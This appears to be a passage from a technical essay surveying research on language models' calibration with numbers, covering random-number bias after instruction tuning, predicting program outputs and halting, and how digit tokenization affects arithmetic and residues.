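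A model would also be wrong to avoid repeats when predicting digits of pi. It should give a 10% probability that the next digit is the same as the last one, even after several repeats. For example, pi has six nines in a row starting at the 762nd decimal place.

### Before and after instruction tuning

West and Potts also tested single random draws. They collected 1,500 numbers from 0 to 10 from each of two pretrained Llama 3.1 models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and from four instruction-tuned versions of each. Every model chose 7 most often, but by a standard measure, the tuned models' draws were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the pretrained models' draws. Meta's tuned version picked 7 most of the time. The larger models' draws were less even than those of the smaller ones.

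The models also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the probabilities of their next move. A player that gives each move a probability of one third cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent knows. The pretrained 70B model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. Failing to randomise made the models lose more often than they won, even though it need not involve any false belief.

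Ansari avoided sampling error by calculating the probability of every possible reply. For a number n, this is

P(n) = P(the model writes the tokens of n) × P(it stops there),

added up over spellings with and without a space in front. The second factor is necessary because "17" begins with "1". Without it, the probability of replying "1" could include cases in which the model goes on to write "17".

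He compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of 15 open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. For whole numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned version's distribution was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. He could not use two other pairs because their tuned models rarely answered with just a number.

The size of the change varied widely. Gemma 3 4B's total variation distance rose from 14% to 97%, almost the maximum, and its tuned version picked the number 17 more than 99.9% of the time. SmolLM2 1.7B's rose only from 15% to 26%. The pretrained OLMo 2 7B had the most even distribution, giving its most likely number 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a uniform draw.

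Tuning did not make any single number popular across models. The pretrained Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, at 18%, but its tuned version returned 15 in 99% of cases. The tuned models did all tend to avoid numbers that look too special to be random. They almost never returned the lowest or highest number in the range, and in the range from 1 to 30 they typically gave 10 and 20 only 6% of the probability that a uniform draw would. Pretrained models also returned the endpoints less often than other numbers, but they did not avoid 10 and 20.

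Jang and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through its training and found that its draws became less accurate at each stage after pretraining. The average distance from the target rose from 24% to 32%, then 41%, then 44%. Extra training alone is not enough to cause this. The pretrained Qwen2.5 7B had a distance of 20%, and a version trained further on code had 17%, but the instruction-tuned version had 54%.

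Language models may repeat the same number when asked for a random one because training rewards replies one at a time. If 17 is an acceptable reply, a model earns the same reward by giving it every time. A user who asks only once has no reason to complain, so the problem appears only when someone compares the replies to thousands of requests.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning also worsened calibration on their multiple-choice questions. Tuned models may therefore be overconfident about digits of pi too, but evidence from random draws alone cannot establish this.

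### Small digits in training text

Some preferences for particular digits may come from the training text. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted digits in the 22 terabytes of text used to train OLMo 2. Small digits were much more common than large ones, with frequencies close to Benford's law.

The researchers then gave six open models seven kinds of calculation, such as multiplying two numbers or finding the next term of a sequence. Each problem has a definite answer, so this tests neither random draws nor stated credences. The digits 0 to 9 were equally common across the correct answers, but the models wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral 7B's answers. The skew was stronger when the researchers counted only the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer.

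We would expect this skew if the model falls back on the digit frequencies in its training text when it cannot finish a calculation. Those frequencies are a reasonable base rate for numbers in ordinary text, but not for these problems. Disabling a small set of the model's internal units that favoured particular digits reduced the skew and corrected some answers, which shows that these units helped cause it.

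However, digits can be equally common overall without being equally common in each position. If the correct answers began with small digits more often than large ones, a model unsure of the first digit would be right to favour a 1.

A slight preference of this kind would do little harm to credences about pi's digits. A model that gave 12% to the digit 1 and spread the rest evenly would have an average loss 0.003 bits above the minimum of 3.32 bits. Putting 97% on one digit would add more than a thousand times as much to the minimum loss.

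### Draws with stated odds

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues came closer to testing credences. They gave models short stories about chance events and read the probability of each possible next word. In one story, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The correct probability of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. If it gave the other 0.3% to blue, its average log loss on such draws would be 4.17 bits, compared with 1 bit for the correct probabilities.

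"Red" is the better guess, so a model that must commit to one colour is right to choose it. But the models also responded to surface cues that don't affect the chance of drawing a colour. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour that came first in the prompt, whatever the numbers of marbles, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. GPT-4o mini's choice could also depend on the colour's name.

The models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, and later work shows that further training can reduce the problem. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters to draw from 24 families of distributions. One of their two methods calculates the right probability for each next token. For example, if a model that writes one digit per token has to draw a whole number from 1 to 12, it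 should write 1 first with a probability of 4/12, because four of the 12 numbers begin with 1. After writing the 1, it should stop with a probability of 1/4, because 1, 10, 11 and 12 are equally likely. The other method trains the model on many random draws from the distribution.

Both methods reduced the typical error by a factor of about two to four, including on 12 families of distributions that the models had not seen in training. Some models became worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of calibration, which matches a model's replies to a requested distribution, from calibration of its uncertainty about facts. Such training could therefore teach a model to draw digits evenly without making it less confident about a digit of pi it does not know.

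## Predicting program outputs without running the program

Someone who has not run SHA-256 has nothing to go on when guessing a character of a hash. Most programs give more away. For example, this line of Python adds up the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and prints the remainder after dividing the total by 7:

`print(sum(i*i for i in range(1000)) % 7)`

A reader can tell at a glance that the output is a whole number from 0 to 6. A reader who stops there should give each value a probability of about 14%.

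With a little more work, a reader can find that the squares of 0 to 6 leave remainders of 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, and that this sequence then repeats. The seven remainders add up to 14, a multiple of 7, so complete blocks of seven terms don't affect the output, and only the terms left over after the last complete block matter. The output is 0 if there are 0, 1 or 4 terms left over, 1 if there are 2, 5 if there are 3, 2 if there are 5, and 6 if there are 6. A reader who has worked this out but has not yet divided 1,000 by 7 should give 43% to an output of 0, 14% to each of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and 0% to 3 and 4.

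Since 1,000 is 142 × 7 + 6, six terms are left over and the output is 6. A reader who misses the pattern can still find the output by following the loop through all 1,000 steps.

### How errors add up

Tracing a program means following it step by step. If a reader gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of tracing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is 0.004%. To have an even chance of tracing 1,000 steps correctly, the reader would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time.

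A trace with slips can still end at the right answer, because a later slip may cancel an earlier one. Suppose each slip changes the running remainder to one of the other six values at random. The chance that a trace of n steps ends at the right value is then

1/7 + 6/7 × (1 − 7/6 × 0.01)^n,

which is 41% for 100 steps and 14% for 1,000. The full trace is therefore worth no more than the first glance, and a reader who knows how often they slip should be no more confident after it.

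*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists several kinds of mistakes that language models make when they trace programs: faulty arithmetic, reading the wrong position in a list, misjudging whether a loop should continue, and skipping ahead to a result. Sometimes a model traced the program correctly but then reported a different output.

### Short functions and longer programs

The best-known test of output prediction is CRUXEval, from 2024. It contains 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and written by a language model. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CRUXEval's creators kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work out mentally.

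Small models were often wrong when they answered directly. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B predicted 37.8% of the outputs correctly with direct answers, and 49.3% after further training on direct answers. Models that had trained on execution traces and wrote out the steps did much better.

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested current models on longer programs. They made 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming-contest problems. Each case has a short input and a long one. Without running code or using other tools, the models had to predict the final output for both inputs and, for the long one, the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it.

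| Model | Reasoning | Output, short input | Output, long input | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
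| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all four tasks, written reasoning raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points for the three models tested in both reasoning settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol still got nearly half of the short cases right, so a model can predict the outputs of some real programs almost directly.

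Models made more mistakes when the same program was given a longer input. In 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, switching to the long input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. Among models with high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26. The long inputs also changed which branches the programs took and how large the numbers became, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

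GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls from 93% to 77%, a smaller drop than compounding errors alone might suggest. At a constant error rate per step, 3.6 times as many steps would produce that drop, but in the case that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the loop runs 200 times as often.

That case also shows how a model could avoid most of the work. The program reads a string of zeros and ones, updating two counters and a running total at each character. The long input is 01 repeated 501 times. A reader who traces the first eight characters will find totals of 2, 6, 12 and 20 after successive pairs, which are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. If this pattern continues, the final total is 501 × 502, or 251,502, which is the correct output. The reader has skipped 994 steps without proving that the pattern continues, but should give it a high probability.

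Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot show whether a model traced the program, found a formula or recognised a familiar algorithm. Telling a model about a shortcut did not clearly help. In a small trial on 12 difficult programs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 24 of 36 answers right without a hint and 26 of 36 with a hint that correctly described a useful pattern. When it also had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right with or without the hint.

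### What makes a program hard to predict

The number of steps is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a loop of 1,000 steps with a simple pattern can be easier than 50 irregular steps. This may explain why, in the same study, Chen and colleagues found no clear increase in errors on programs with longer traces after allowing for the model and the type of task. In the simplest version of their analysis, doubling the trace length was associated with 5% higher odds of an error, with an uncertainty range from 1% lower to 11% higher. The number of separate paths through the code did not consistently predict errors either.

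The hardest program by far was a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and no other model setting answered any correctly.

In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) found a clearer link with complexity. Their benchmark, RE2-Bench, has 1,200 problems from earlier tests and from popular Python projects. The researchers sorted the problems into a simpler and a more complex group using nine measures, including nested loops and conditions, calls to other parts of the program and the number of variables. Most problems from the earlier tests, including CRUXEval, were simple.

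Ten models performed on average 36% worse at predicting outputs on the complex group. They struggled most with nested loops and conditions. The problems they got wrong also had longer chains of functions calling other functions. These measures were more predictive here than in Chen and colleagues' study, probably because the programs varied more, from toy functions to parts of large libraries.

Models can handle a long path through a program if they do not have to find the path themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of the lines a program had executed and asked for an input that would make it execute exactly those lines. The 509 paths averaged 233 statements, including 103 decisions such as whether to repeat a loop. The best models found a correct input for more than 65% of the paths. A reader who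 made one error per hundred statements would trace 233 statements correctly only 10% of the time. But this task differs from tracing because the list already gives the outcome of every decision, and the model only has to find an input that fits them all.

Models often fail when a task removes most shortcuts. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to apply the rules of abstract machines. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such machines by power, from those with a small fixed memory up to Turing machines, which can carry out any computation. In one task, a machine checks whether "abba" reads the same in both directions, and the model must report how many steps the machine takes, its final state and how many marks of each kind it leaves. OpenAI's o3 did best, getting every part of the answer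 right on 27.8% of tasks.

The researchers then compared models' success with the running time of an ordinary program that solves the same task. For the three harder groups of tasks, 28 of the 30 correlations were negative, so models generally did worse where the program took longer. For the two easier groups, 13 of 20 were positive. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, partly because every program finished in under a thousandth of a second, which makes running time a noisy measure of the number of steps. Each group also had fewer than about 30 tasks, and the models all answered the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

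Taking DeepSeek V3.1's most common answer over 32 attempts raised its accuracy only a little, from 12.5% for a single attempt to 17.4%. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 39.1% of the tasks, so on many tasks the model could reach the right answer but gave one particular wrong answer more often. Using each answer's share of the attempts as the model's credence would therefore often assign the highest probability to a wrong output.

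### Running code and simulating it

Running a program removes almost all doubt about its output, but it does not show whether the program does what its author intended. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that involves both kinds of doubt. The model receives an input and a description of what a program should do, and must predict the correct output. It could write a program and run it, but the program might contain a mistake. It could instead write pseudocode, an informal description of a program's steps, and trace the steps itself, but it might make a mistake in the tracing.

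Their system, DuET, uses both methods. It collects ten answers from each and picks the output with the most votes, giving extra weight to a method whose ten answers all agree. With GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, it got 81.1% of outputs right. With voting, running generated code got 75.5% right, and predicting outputs without writing any code or pseudocode got 74.2%.

The two methods failed on different problems, as a smaller set shows:

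| Generated code | Running the code | Simulating pseudocode | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86.7% | 97.3% |
| Wrong | 39.4% | 53.9% | 51.1% |

Simulation often beat running the generated code when the trace was no longer than about 100 steps, but it did worse on longer traces. A model should therefore trust its simulation less as the trace gets longer, and the generated code less as the task gets harder to program. DuET does not estimate the risk of error in either method for each problem, but it gives extra weight to unanimous answers, which is a crude substitute.

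### Altered symbols and misleading comments

Some studies change how a program looks, or what its symbols mean, to find out whether models follow the rules of the programming language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models programs in a small language based on C, along with formal rules for running them. Some versions changed the rules so that + meant subtraction and 2 + 2 equaled 0. The rules helped several models when the symbols had their usual meanings, but performance fell sharply when the meanings changed.

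The prompt included the new rule for +, so the a usual meaning, addition, was only a surface cue for these models. A reader without that information should assume that + between two numbers means addition, as it does in ordinary code.

A sharp fall could also mean that models find any unfamiliar language difficult. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) can help to separate these explanations because it includes some programs in which operators have swapped meanings and others in which the operators are disguised. A disguised operator has no familiar meaning to mislead the model, so more errors on swapped operators than on disguised ones would suggest that the model is applying the usual meanings out of habit.

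*CodeCrash* (2025) tests models on code with false comments, such as a comment that a variable has no effect on the output when it does. Comments don't change what a program does, but the paper reports that models' predictions are fragile when the comments are misleading. Comments in real programs are usually true, so a reader who has no time to trace the code has some reason to believe them, but no longer has that reason after tracing it.

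Models may also do better on code that resembles their own. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) had five models write solutions to the same programming problems and kept only the problems that all five solved. Each model then predicted the outputs of its own programs and of the others'. Every model did best on its own code. On HumanEval, a set of short problems, DeepSeek-V3 got 85.5% right for its own programs but 48.7% for those of o1 with low reasoning effort.

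All the programs for a given problem passed the same tests, so the correct outputs didn't depend on who wrote the code. But authorship is not purely a surface cue, because two programs can reach the same output by different steps, some easier to follow than others. Gao and colleagues tried to remove the effect of style by having each model rewrite the code before tracing it. On HumanEval, this raised DeepSeek-V3's score for o1's programs only to 53.9%. On harder problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, it raised the score from 36.9% to 47.6%, close to the model's 48.8% on its own code. Unfamiliar style may therefore explain most of the gap on LiveCodeBench but little of it on HumanEval.

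Models did much worse overall on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, even on their own programs. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.1% to 57.3%. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its problems many times, while the LiveCodeBench problems date from after o1's training data ends. The LiveCodeBench problems are also harder. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because a model got credit for a program only if it predicted the output for every test input, and HumanEval had about 7 inputs per program while LiveCodeBench had about 15. If errors on different inputs were independent, DeepSeek-R1 would have got about 99% of single outputs right on HumanEval and 96% on LiveCodeBench. Under the same assumption, testing 15 inputs per program would have lowered its HumanEval score from 92% to about 84%.

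None of these studies tests models on a famous program with one line changed. That would test more directly whether models recall the original program's output when given the changed version.

### Confidence in a predicted output

All the results so far are about accuracy. Research on confidence has focused on programs that models write. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that a model's uncertainty while it writes a program does not reliably identify the programs that fail. No published study appears to have tested whether models' probabilities for the output of a given program are calibrated.

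A model's confidence does not always fall as it predicts further ahead in a program. Some of the models in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* predicted a program's state from 1 to 10 steps ahead, and they were fairly often more confident about a later state than about the next one. This need not be a mistake, since a later state can be easier to predict if, for example, the program has reset a variable by then.

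The program that sums squares would make a good test of calibration. A tester could replace 1,000 with random limits, ask for a direct answer and record the probabilities the model gives to the digits 0 to 6. A model that gives all seven digits equal probability should have an average log loss of 2.81 bits. A model that uses how often each digit occurs in the repeating pattern, but cannot divide the limit by 7, could reach 2.13 bits and would give almost no probability to 3 or 4. A model that completes the calculation should have a loss close to zero. The same model could be tested with written reasoning, using sums with a much longer cycle.

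### Whether a program halts

A program with a loop may never produce an output, and running it for a limited time cannot prove that it never will. Meta's researchers trained Code World Model (CWM) on records of program runs, and expected it to have difficulty predicting whether a program would halt. But in *CWM* (2025), they report that when CWM and another model, Qwen3, reasoned at length, both predicted this correctly about 94% of the time on a set of Python programs.

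In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) used harder material, 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software that checks other software. A model had to decide whether each program halts on every possible input, and 65.6% do. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right with the share of programs of that kind that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table also shows how often ten answers to the same question disagreed.

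| Answers from | F1, halts | F1, does not halt | Ten answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 8% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 30% |
| Always "halts" | 0.79 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4o, the only one of the five models that does not reason at length before answering, had a lower F1 score for halting programs than a rule that always answers "halts". This is partly because it answered "unknown" in 26% of cases, which counts as a mistake in this score.

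Under the competition's own scoring, a correct "halts" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32 and "unknown" scores 0. Answering "halts" is therefore worthwhile only with a credence above 32/34, or about 94%. Someone who knows only the base rate of 66% should answer "unknown" every time. GPT-4o's single answers scored −5,145 points in total, so it would have scored higher by always answering "unknown".

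Sultan and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, taking ten answers to each question and recording "unknown" if any of them disagreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's to 546. GPT-5 reached 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 3,448, behind only the winning program from the competition. Agreement among the ten answers was therefore a useful sign of when to give an answer instead of "unknown". The researchers take GPT-5's consistency as a sign of better calibration, but a model can also give the same wrong answer all ten times.

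The models were much worse at proving that a program runs forever. To do so, they had to describe an endless path through the program in a format that other software could check. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program does not halt, its proof was valid only 41% of the time. A correct prediction of this kind earns 1 point with a valid proof and nothing without one, while a false one loses 16 points. At that rate of valid proofs, predicting that a program does not halt raises GPT-5's expected score only if the prediction has a more than 97% chance of being correct.

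Part of the difficulty was the answer format. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid path 80% of the time, but stated exactly which inputs make the program run forever 87% of the time. On another 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares, it found the exact inputs 77% of the time.

All the models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several processes at once. Replacing the names of functions and variables with uninformative ones made no difference, which suggests the models were not relying on them. This is a milder test than adding false comments, because an uninformative name does not point towards a wrong answer.

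These results are consistent with Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide halting in every case, because a method can still be right about most of the programs people write. The competition's programs are also a favourable sample, since each comes with a known answer.

Nobody knows whether some very short programs halt. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody has found an odd one or proved that none exists. A program that checks the odd numbers in turn and stops at the first perfect one takes only a few lines. A reasoner can assign a probability to its halting, but nobody can yet score that probability in a benchmark.

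## How numbers are split into tokens and what that changes

Adding commas to a number doesn't change its value, just as renaming variables doesn't change a program's output. If a model adds 8,302,080 and 3,529,456 correctly but fails on 8302080 and 3529456, the cause must be how the numbers are written. This matters because it determines which digits the model receives together as one token.

### Single digits and groups of three

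Developers fix the rule for splitting text into tokens before they train a model. Early rules gave a token to any string that was common enough in a sample of text, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not (*Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse, 2024). Later rules are more regular. Llama 2 splits every number into single digits. GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two models split 12345.6789 into 123, 45, the decimal point, 678 and 9. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also have a single token for each whole number up to 999.

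People group digits in threes from the right, so they read 8302080 as 8, 302 and 080. A model that groups from the left receives 830, 208 and 0. The two groupings agree only when the number of digits is a multiple of three. Adding commas makes such a model group from the right, because none of its tokens contains both a digit and a comma.

### Which residues are cheap

Number base decided which divisors Charton's small transformers learned to recognise, and grouping has a similar effect on how much work a residue takes. Groups of three from the right are convenient for 7, 11 and 13. Since 1,000 is one less than 1,001, a number has the same residue modulo 1,001 as the alternating sum of its groups, and 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. For 123456789,

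789 − 456 + 123 = 456,

which leaves 1 when divided by 7, 5 when divided by 11 and 1 when divided by 13. The full number leaves the same remainders.

This method fails if the groups start from the left and the last one is short. The number 1234567 then becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the alternating sum is 7 − 456 + 123 = −326, which has residue 3 modulo 7. Grouping from the right gives 567 − 234 + 1 = 334, which has the correct residue, 5. To get this residue from the left-hand groups, a reasoner has to notice that only one digit follows the full groups, multiply their alternating sum by 10 and add the digit. This gives 10 × (456 − 123) + 7 = 3,337, which has residue 5. With two digits left over, the multiplier is 100.

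| Residue modulo | Single digits | Threes from the right | Threes from the left, last group short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 | Last token | Last token | Last token |
| 8 | Last three tokens | Last token | Last two tokens |
| 3 or 9 | Sum of tokens | Sum of tokens | Sum of tokens |
| 11 | Alternating sum | Alternating sum | Alternating sum, corrected if two digits are left over |
| 7 or 13 | Sum with weights that repeat every six digits | Alternating sum | Alternating sum, corrected |

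The way a number is split into tokens affects the credence that a reasoner with little time should give. Someone who has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors of 10463 should give it a 41% chance of being prime. If they see it as 10 and 463, one subtraction gives 453, which is not a multiple of 7, 11 or 13, and the credence rises to 56%. If they see it as 104 and 63, subtracting one part from the other does not reliably show whether 7 is a factor. A model could therefore give "10463" and "10,463" different credences and be calibrated on numbers written either way. It would still fail the coherence check that requires equal credences for the two spellings. With more computation, it could regroup the digits and remove the difference.

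Language models may or may not use this shortcut. A tester could check by asking whether multiples of 7 are prime, writing the numbers with and without commas, and seeing whether the probability of "Yes" falls further with the commas.

### Grouping and addition

Grouping from the right also suits addition. In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, each group of the answer is the sum of the corresponding groups: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In general, a model also has to add any carry and keep only the last three digits of each sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that small models trained on addition with such tokens have to add the groups modulo 1,000. Grouped from the left, the numbers become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer becomes 118, 315, 36, none of which is the sum of the corresponding groups.

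Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, after giving them eight solved examples. When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right and GPT-4 got 84.4%. With commas, they got 97.8% and 98.9%.

Nearly all of GPT-3.5's extra errors came from sums whose answer was longer than both inputs, as in the example above. In a larger test, it got only 8.25% of these sums right without commas. It always got the first three digits right, and whenever it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the fourth digit was wrong.

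The fourth digit is the first one in the answer's second token. In the example, adding the first groups gives 830 + 352 = 1,182. Its first three digits fill the answer's first token, and the 2 goes in the second, where a carry from the next groups makes it a 3. GPT-3.5's errors on this digit varied widely in size, though being off by one was slightly more common. If its only fault had been omitting carries, the digit would have been one too low whenever it was wrong. GPT-3.5 did no better on this digit than a random guess, which is right 10% of the time. A calibrated model with the same weakness would give the first three digits a probability near 100% and each possible fourth digit about 10%.

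The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference. Nearly all of the few remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where the carry from the next group is added.

Commas might also help because they add tokens, which could give a model more computation, or because they make numbers look more like those in ordinary text. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas when they marked groups from the right. Separators that marked groups from the left didn't help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

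GPT-3.5 could also add the separators itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with separators before answering, it did almost as well as when the problem already contained them. Using separators only in the answer helped much less. Rewriting the problem first therefore made up for a step that the model did not take when it answered directly.

### Newer models

The effect was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. They did not compare later models. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. All did very well on addition, even with little or no written reasoning, so grouping can hardly reduce their accuracy much on sums of seven to nine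 digits.

Bie and colleagues found that when adding longer numbers, leading models of 2024 and 2025 sometimes shifted one number by a few places first. Misaligned groups of digits are a plausible cause, since a model that matches groups by their order from the left will add digits of different place value.

### Numbers as strings and as quantities

Models have to learn from text whether 911 is a quantity or a string of characters, such as a phone number. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings with two measures. One is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The other is the distance between quantities,

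d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|),

which for positive numbers is 1 minus the smaller divided by the larger. The numbers 199 and 200 are far apart as strings, with three changes, but their distance as quantities is only 0.005. For 100 and 900, the edit distance is 1 and the distance as quantities is 0.89.

Quantity and edit distance together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. Quantity alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%. The ratings shifted towards quantity when the numbers were written as int(911), programmers' notation for a whole number, and towards spelling when they were written as str(911), the notation for a string of text. But edit distance still explained 16% of the variation with the int() notation.

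The grouping of digits into tokens cannot directly explain this, because each of these numbers was a single token. The models must have learned how the tokens are spelled. A rating based on spelling is not wrong, since the question did not specify a kind of similarity.

A second test removed the ambiguity. A model was told that a chemical was needed at 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791, without showing any working. Only the right choice ever had the same first digit as the target, so comparing first digits was enough. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 0.02% of cases with three-digit numbers and 0.41% with five-digit ones. Llama 3.1 70B chose wrongly in 11% and 19% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 37% and 47%. A random choice would be wrong half the time, so the 47% may reflect guessing more than a preference for similar spelling.

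*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) finds a stronger version of the problem in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Even in recent large models, the models' similarity scores for numbers follow shared characters more closely than numerical distance.

### Comparing 9.11 and 9.9

A well-known trick question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. A model that reads up to three digits at a time receives 11 and 9 after the decimal points, and comparing these as whole numbers gives the wrong answer. With single-digit tokens, it would compare 1 with 9 first. Software version numbers in the training text add to the confusion, because version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

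Almost all the models that Kreitner and colleagues tested were perfect at finding the smallest or largest number in a list, sorting numbers and placing a number in the right interval. The tests included decimals but did not single out pairs like 9.11 and 9.9, so a weakness limited to such pairs might barely affect the averages. To isolate the effect of context, a tester could present the same pair once as prices and once as software versions.

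### One token for a whole number

Some researchers propose replacing digit groups with a single token whose internal values are calculated from the number. In FoNE, Zhou and colleagues use pairs of waves,

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)), with T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

Each pair is a point on a circle. For x = 18 and T = 10, the point has gone around the circle 1.8 times, and the 0.8 gives the last digit, 8. With T = 100, the point gives the last two digits. Shorter periods give the digits after the decimal point. Trained models develop similar periodic features on their own.

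Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sums of six-digit decimals. With FoNE, a model reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples, compared with 409,600 with ordinary tokens. On a multiplication task with products of up to eight digits, accuracy was 98.6% with FoNE, 81.2% with single-digit tokens and 8.1% with tokens of up to three digits. Training with FoNE also took about half as long as with the multi-digit tokens and less than a third as long as with single digits, because each number took one token.

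When the researchers used waves with periods based on 5 instead of 10, the model could not distinguish digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, and its accuracy on six-digit addition fell to about 1.5%. This is close to the one in 64, or 1.6%, expected from guessing between two candidates for each of six digits.

FoNE makes residues modulo 2, 5 and powers of 10 easy to obtain, but not those modulo 3 or 7. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee) instead uses one pair of waves per prime. A model could then read the residue modulo 7 directly, much as Lowry-Duda's models received residues as input, and use it to avoid giving a multiple of 7 a high probability of being prime.

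### Numbers as bits

Encoding numbers as waves turns addition into rotation, because the angles for two numbers add up to the angle for their sum. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and Kreitner and colleagues argue that a model has to recover the digits from the waves, multiply them and convert the result back. They propose BitTokens, which use the 64 bits that computers normally use to store a decimal number: one for the sign, 11 for the size as a power of two and 52 for the digits in binary. The token also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, which helps with division.

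In their tests, small models with BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. Models with FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' results, since the numbers in these tests had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to nearly 10^15.

With BitTokens, it is not easy to tell whether a whole number is odd, because the bit that shows this has no fixed position. It is the second of the 52 bits for 7 and the thirteenth for 10463, so a model has to use the number's size to find the right one.

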